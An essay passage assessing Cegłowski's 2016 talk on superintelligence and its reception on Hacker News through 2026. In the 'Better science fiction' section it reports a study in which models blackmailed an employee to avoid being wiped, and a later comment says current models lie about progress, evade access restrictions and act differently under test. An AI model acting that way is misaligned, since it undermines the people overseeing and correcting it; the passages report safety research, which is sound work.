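or about 4.8%.

The speaker's result supports Cegłowski, because even a listener who feels utterly convinced should still think the claim is almost certainly false. Being convinced by a more charming speaker is weaker evidence still. If a speaker persuades 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, being persuaded is no evidence at all.

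The check supports MIRI, because it multiplies the odds by 50. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the probability from 4.8% to about 71%, so a low starting probability doesn't justify ignoring later evidence. Even 4.8% would be an alarming chance of human extinction. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that a suspicious resemblance to failed prophecies is a reason to lower the starting probability only once. The urgency, the immortality and the appeals for money are all parts of one resemblance to religion, so Cegłowski can't count each as a separate reason to lower it.

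Whether a good argument lets listeners check a claim or merely persuades them depends on what they can verify. A mathematician who can verify each line of a proof comes close to checking the result, while someone who just can't think of a reply has only heard a good speaker. Most of Cegłowski's audience were probably closer to the second position, since they were web developers listening to claims about minds that didn't yet exist.

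In the June 2026 thread, the user andai tried to leave the probability out of the argument. If the fear of superintelligence is mistaken, andai wrote, the worst result is that we were too cautious, and if it is justified, we all die. OkayPhysicist called this Pascal's wager in a cyberpunk costume. Blaise Pascal had argued that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite and believers give up little. OkayPhysicist asked why andai wasn't a monk, since anyone who accepts the wager about AI should accept the original too. dweinus mentioned "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

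These replies work if the probability of disaster is minuscule, but not if it is 4.8% or even 0.15%, since homeowners routinely insure against fires that are about as unlikely in any one year. andai also assumed that excessive caution does almost no harm, but a long delay to a technology that could cure diseases would lead to deaths it could have prevented. So neither the wager nor the comparison with Pascal can replace an estimate of the risk.

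### Better science fiction

According to Cegłowski, the field lacked good checks in 2016. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". String theory is a proposed theory of fundamental physics that is extremely hard to test with existing instruments. MIRI conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem", and said it tried to make its ideas precise enough for others to find the mistakes.

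Ten years later, researchers can run some of the experiments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

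The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced the figure only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the figure fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked equally well, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) builds on these methods, applying similar training to an openly available model to study what happens when later training rewards misbehaviour.

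Bostrom expects machines with many different goals to resist being switched off, and the blackmail seems to be good evidence for this. Some of the models' output even included his reason, that they couldn't serve their goal after being decommissioned. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction it had learned from. If they're right, the test might give the same result even if Bostrom were wrong, which makes it a weaker check than the one in the example above.

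Cegłowski ended his discussion of AI cosplay with "We need better scifi!" and recommended the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. He was thinking of human readers. Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar with the models. They trained them on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

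So the comparison with string theory is out of date, at least for questions about how existing systems behave and how training changes them. It still applies to some extent to minds far beyond ours, since nobody has one to test. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models is an unsolved problem and that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

### Surveillance, distraction and the backlash

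Cegłowski closes the talk with the charge that matters most to him. He says machine learning gives companies and governments a powerful means of social control, and the people in charge of it are "distracted by a crazy idea". He wants programmers to think about how people use AI to exploit one another and carelessly build immoral behaviour into automated systems. In the 2026 thread, the user api likewise complained that talk of a hard takeoff distracts from propaganda, mass surveillance and home-made weapons.

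MIRI expects the opposite, that attention to one danger of AI will help draw attention to others. It also argues that long-term problems look harder and so need an earlier start. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read warnings of catastrophe remained just as alert to present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and worried about those more than about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also found that the public responds more to nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than to extinction.

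That is good evidence against the claim that doomsday warnings distract the public. But Cegłowski was accusing the people who run the industry, and a survey of ordinary readers can't show how executives spend their time or money. His case against them also has a gap, because a company that sells advertising has a commercial reason to collect data whether or not its managers worry about superintelligence.

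He also predicted that the "skull-and-dagger behavior" of the technology elite would provoke a backlash from non-technical people who don't like being manipulated. jjulius quoted this passage in June 2026 and commented, "How right the author was." A much larger sign of public anger came on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, Bonatesta (2026) counted only one result in the industry's favour, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones.

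Many of these places held votes because residents were already angry and had organised, so they were not a random sample of the country. Even so, 40 out of 41 is a backlash, and Cegłowski deserves credit for expecting one. The evidence gives less support to his explanation for it. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) quotes an organiser in northern Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Residents also objected to pollution and heavy water use, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. The demand for local control comes closest to the resentment Cegłowski had in mind, but people can resent a higher electricity bill without having any view about Sam Altman's beliefs.

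## How Hacker News received the talk, from 2016 to 2026

Searches by title and by the first thread's item number found no readable copy of the large December 2016 and November 2018 threads, so there is no evidence for or against the claim that the forum mostly approved of the talk in 2016.

The forum was arguing about runaway AI long before Cegłowski spoke. In October 2010, users discussed a blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in Hacker News' *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The Singularity Institute was MIRI's earlier name. One commenter was unimpressed by people's certainty that a hard takeoff is even possible. The commenter argued that design is hard and that each new version of an AI would probably not be clever enough to make up for the extra difficulty of designing the next one, in which case progress would level off or grow only logarithmically.

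Some made-up numbers show what this depends on. Suppose that the nth improvement takes 2ⁿ units of design work, and that by then the machine can do n units a year. The improvement takes

2ⁿ / n years,

so the first six take 2, 2, 2.7, 4, 6.4 and 10.7 years. The machine keeps getting better, but more and more slowly. If it could instead do 3ⁿ units a year, each improvement would take (2/3)ⁿ years, and any number of them would fit into two years. The 2010 commenter was betting on something like the first case. Cegłowski made a similar bet six years later, with less precision and better jokes.

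Bostrom's book had admirers on the forum too. In January 2015, davidrusu recommended it to anyone who wanted a better feel for the problem, and that April nfg recommended it to "thoughtful" people, according to HackerNews Readings, a site that collects the forum's book recommendations. After the talk, in July 2017, kbeguir called the book "a must" in a discussion of the best books on AI, according to HN Books, a similar site. Both sites collect mentions of books, so they will include more fans than critics, and they can't show which side was larger.

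### The thread of June 2026

The balance of opinion can be measured only in the June 2026 Hacker News thread. By 4 June it had about 34 top-level comments, which are comments on the submission itself rather than replies to other users. The table sorts them by how they respond to the talk. Approving comments praise the talk or endorse a passage. Rejecting comments call it bad or dispute something in it. Reframing comments leave Cegłowski's case aside and offer a different worry or reason for doubt.

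| Response | Comments | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | 5 | stared, WithinReason, jjulius, keybored, one unnamed |
| Rejecting | 12 | emtel, holmesworcester, cjcole, silexia, reducesuffering, socalgal2, andai, CGMthrowaway, tdesilva, usernametaken29, jokoon, one unnamed |
| Reframing | 11 | blamestross, gnarlouse, Animats, willis936, dmos62, alex-reyss, d_silin, everyone, kreyenborgi, Cpoll, andai |
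| Side matters | 6 | jelder, dang, zafka, haberdasher, andai, one unnamed |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls, and moving two or three comments would change the totals, but it would still be true that few people who commented on the talk in 2026 praised it. That doesn't mean the forum disliked it. The submission collected 114 points in about six hours, and people who agree with an essay have less reason to comment than people who want to correct it.

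Not everyone who disliked the talk feared superintelligence. Five commenters outside the approving group, alex-reyss, d_silin, everyone, blamestross and jokoon, doubted the danger for their own reasons. Others thought Cegłowski had conceded too much. He had said that enough people took the scenario seriously for it to deserve a reply, and tdesilva answered "no we don't". CGMthrowaway rejected the premise that the brain is ordinary matter, arguing that nobody can make a soul out of matter. On this view, a machine might still make us extinct, as an asteroid might, but it could never replace us. magarnicle, who is also religious, thought it unwise to rely so heavily on one thing a machine supposedly can't do, because a machine might turn out to do it.

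An unnamed commenter asked Claude about the same premise and posted the answer. According to the answer, the talk treats Penrose like a religious doubter and offers "a headcount, not an argument", since Cegłowski says only that most people will accept the premise. This is true, but Cegłowski was setting out what Bostrom's argument needs. Granting the premise doesn't weaken his own argument, and if Penrose is right, Bostrom's is weaker.

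Much of the thread strayed from the talk. The first comment pointed out that there is no record of a cheetah killing an adult human, which led to a long discussion of whether people can outrun horses. Another popular subject was *SOMA*, a horror game in which an AI keeps humanity alive in forms that its victims would rather not be in. In a copy of the thread from about six hours after the submission, 23 of roughly 147 comments are about cheetahs, races and being hunted, and 18 belong to the discussion of *SOMA*, which together make up more than a quarter of the total. Over the next three days, Jach and the_af added some very long comments about how far a player can identify with the game's hero.

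Cegłowski posts on the forum as idlewords, a name that doesn't appear among the commenters. Jach submitted MIRI's reply to the talk as a separate story on 2 June.

### What the admirers admired

All five approving comments were about the outside view. WithinReason quoted the plea for better science fiction, and jjulius quoted the prediction of a backlash. keybored wrote that it takes a certain degree of intelligence to be convinced by stupid ideologies. None of the five defended the arguments about cats, emus or brain surgery, although ethin and fragmede defended the one about cats further down the page.

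stared liked the essay because people tend to imagine advanced AI as the God of Abraham, who knows everything, can do anything and will judge us. stared expected something messier and closer to biology, like the ocean in Lem's novel *Solaris*. tim333 had heard the comparison with God only from sceptics, and thought that most people who expect such machines imagine a chess computer that is also good at other kinds of thinking. stared replied that it came mostly from the LessWrong crowd, and gave the example of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it.

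Jach asked for links and said that the LessWrong crowd had never endorsed the basilisk. Jach added that the paper clip machine doesn't judge anyone and needs to know only enough to make paper clips. This answers the claim about judgement well, but it answers stared's wider point less well, and Jach admitted that a machine able to colonise galaxies looks roughly all-powerful by our standards.

wamatt had been to LessWrong meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 2010s and remembered "a faith vibe". Nobody seemed keen to define what being rational meant, and newcomers heard that it would all make sense once they had read enough. wamatt had met the same answer in Christian apologetics, where anyone with doubts needed to study more theology. This is one person's memory, and a fond one, but it comes from someone who was there, while Cegłowski's householder judges the visitors by their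 robes.

The unnamed admirer went further, agreeing with a description of MIRI as a doomsday cult and comparing its writings to those of Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997. Jach had some sympathy, having once avoided a Seattle meetup after hearing that the meetups there began with a sort of prayer. But Jach then listed the features one would expect of a cult and found that MIRI lacked most of them. MIRI has no supernatural doctrine, doesn't teach that only a chosen few will be saved and doesn't tell people to give up their jobs, money and families. Jach used the outside view properly by comparing the group with a list of features instead of relying on a general impression.

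### Ten years on

Even hostile readers thought Cegłowski had described Bostrom's position well. holmesworcester wrote that, unlike most attacks on the idea of AI doom, the talk "actually understands the case for it". famouswaffles enjoyed the opening so much that the rest was a disappointment, "just one bad argument after another". silexia found none of the arguments persuasive and told people to read Bostrom's book instead.

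reducesuffering wrote that everything certain people had worried about had come true and that they were vindicated. The evidence was that engineers at the leading companies were using AI agents to improve their models, that the companies were in an arms race, and that Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. The first two are things that Bostrom's side expected and that the talk gave listeners little reason to expect. Nvidia's share price is weaker evidence, because investors would pay as much for a useful and obedient technology as for a dangerous one. And "everything" is too strong while humanity is still here to argue about it.

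zarzavat thought that the theory of a hard takeoff had been too conservative. Nobody needed a machine that improves itself, only "a ridiculous amount of money", which investors supplied because they were afraid of missing out. zarzavat also thought that AI had been easier to build than people expected ten years ago and easier to align than they had feared, and that the people using it were the ones who were hard to control.

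The claim about money leaves out new ideas. When d_silin asked how a machine could keep improving the matrix multiplication that AI runs on, crlang44 replied that progress had instead come from new network designs, such as the transformer, and from different data and training methods. These advances took ideas as well as money, and they also count against Cegłowski, who had played down the role of algorithms.

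On alignment, ToValueFunfetti replied that current models flatter their users, lie about their progress, get round access restrictions and behave differently when they notice a test. Some of that may be due to bad training rather than bad intentions, but ToValueFunfetti thought it premature to call alignment easy before anyone had a well-behaved model even for programming. The break-in at Hugging Face that METR described in August supports that view. Cegłowski would have liked zarzavat's remark about people, because he ended the talk by warning about what people would do to one another with AI.

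Animats wrote that the real problems had turned out to be flattery, confident mistakes, square miles of data centres and far too much training data, and that "None of that was predicted." This is unfair to Cegłowski on the last point, because he said in 2016 that AI was succeeding because developers fed it enormous amounts of data. internet_points quoted his closing words about people exploiting other people and thought the main point still stood. kreyenborgi picked a passage that has aged worse, in which a devious machine persuades us to connect it to the internet. People needed no persuading and made the connection as soon as they had something they called AI.

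### Companies in place of gods

Several comments changed the subject to power. gnarlouse wanted to talk about "Billionaire Alignment". blamestross compared superintelligence to grey goo, an old fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume the world. Such machines would have to compete with living things, which already copy themselves. blamestross thought that a new kind of mind would likewise have to compete with companies, governments and religions that are already smarter than any person. The worry was that these institutions would absorb AI, as early cells absorbed the bacteria that became their power supply, and grow even stronger.

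This is close to Cegłowski's conclusion, except that Cegłowski thought superintelligence distracted attention from the powerful, while blamestross expected the powerful to produce it and use it. If blamestross is right, someone worried about surveillance has a reason to care how capable the machines become.

The longest political argument began in the thread about cheetahs. cute_boi wrote that leopards do attack people, and likened them to the AI companies telling everyone that they would lose their jobs. ctoth defended Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for warning about a technology that he was also building. ctoth argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI closed tomorrow, others would carry on, because everybody now knows that more computing power gives more capable models. "Physics allows it, so it will happen", ctoth wrote. mbgerring replied that physics also allows clean electricity, which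 still struggles to get funding, and that AI got its funding through the "ideological capture of a small handful of obscenely wealthy people".

That is a stronger form of Cegłowski's charge against the believers, and the next commenters put numbers to it. ctoth pointed out that training GPT-2, an early language model, cost $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026, a nearly 600-fold drop. YeGoblynQueenne answered that nobody uses GPT-2 any more and that the newest models probably cost billions. Both can be right. A government could hardly stop people from building a model that was new seven years ago, but it could find a project that costs billions and fills a data centre, which is why somesortofthing thought a treaty between the United States and China could work. aidenn0 doubted that anyone could stop AI, but objected that the people giving the warnings were also speeding it up and leaving everyone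 less time to prepare.

### Was it a template?

The claim that the talk became a template for later scepticism could mean that people kept posting the link, cited the talk in discussions of other subjects, or repeated its arguments without mentioning it.

People kept posting the link. In June 2026, an unnamed commenter linked to the big threads of 2016 and 2018 and to a 2023 item, number 36098332, that isn't on dang's list. The forum numbers its items in order, so this one came later than the January 2023 submission that dang found. But reposting shows only that readers remembered the talk and thought others should see it.

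The best evidence that people cite the talk comes from the commenter stared, who has "very often referred to it when someone talks about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most things people can). The commenter gave no dates or examples and didn't say whether this was on Hacker News. Other readers likely cite the talk too, but one person's comment doesn't show that doing so is common on Hacker News.

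The talk's arguments do recur in later discussions. In another Hacker News thread of June 2026, a commenter was much less afraid of rogue agents than of "a permanent underclass" living on scraps and the security apparatus that would keep it in line. Cegłowski ends his talk with very similar concerns. In a discussion of *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, satvikpendem questioned whether we can understand what a superintelligence would consist of, which recalls Cegłowski's complaint about vague definitions. But people can worry about inequality or question a definition without having heard the talk, and commenters on the forum had already raised the doubts about takeoff by 2010.

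Better evidence of the talk's influence would be other threads full of Cegłowski's own examples and phrases, such as the emus, the idle roommate or AI cosplay. The sceptics of June 2026 didn't rely on these even when discussing the talk itself. d_silin compared recursive self-improvement to perpetual motion, alex-reyss said that the theory wrongly treats intelligence as optimisation without constraints, and everyone blamed the companies' hype. api's theory was that "smart-dumb" people use their intelligence to defend absurd ideas. This is close to Cegłowski's title, but api traced it to arguments with believers in grey goo and with a brilliant man who thought that the moon landings were fake. The talk looks more like a favourite statement of views that programmers already held, or reached by themselves, than the source of those views.

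### Readers elsewhere, and Cegłowski since

Readers outside Hacker News have received the talk more warmly. In a 2016 Boing Boing post, a science fiction author who had used superintelligent machines in stories nevertheless called the belief in them "fundamentally evidence-free". Roblog's author recommended the text in February 2021, having dug it out and re-read it "over and over again". In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Icelandic web developer Baldur Bjarnason posted the passage about religion and the "nerd Apocalypse" with the comment "Still accurate". Boing Boing wrote about the talk again in June 2026.

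Bloggers mostly link to things they like, so a few friendly notes are weak evidence of general opinion. Still, Bjarnason chose the same half of the talk as the admirers on Hacker News, and that half is harder to refute with new models because it is about people. Elsewhere, Liron Shapira, who argues that AI is likely to destroy humanity, devoted a hostile episode of his podcast to the talk in August 2024.

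Cegłowski still has the text on Idle Words and lists the talk on his CV. He is now looking for work with organisations that consider AI transformative. This departs from his description of AI risk as string theory for programmers, but it isn't a retraction. Someone can expect AI to transform society and still think that no machine will redesign itself and kill everyone within days.
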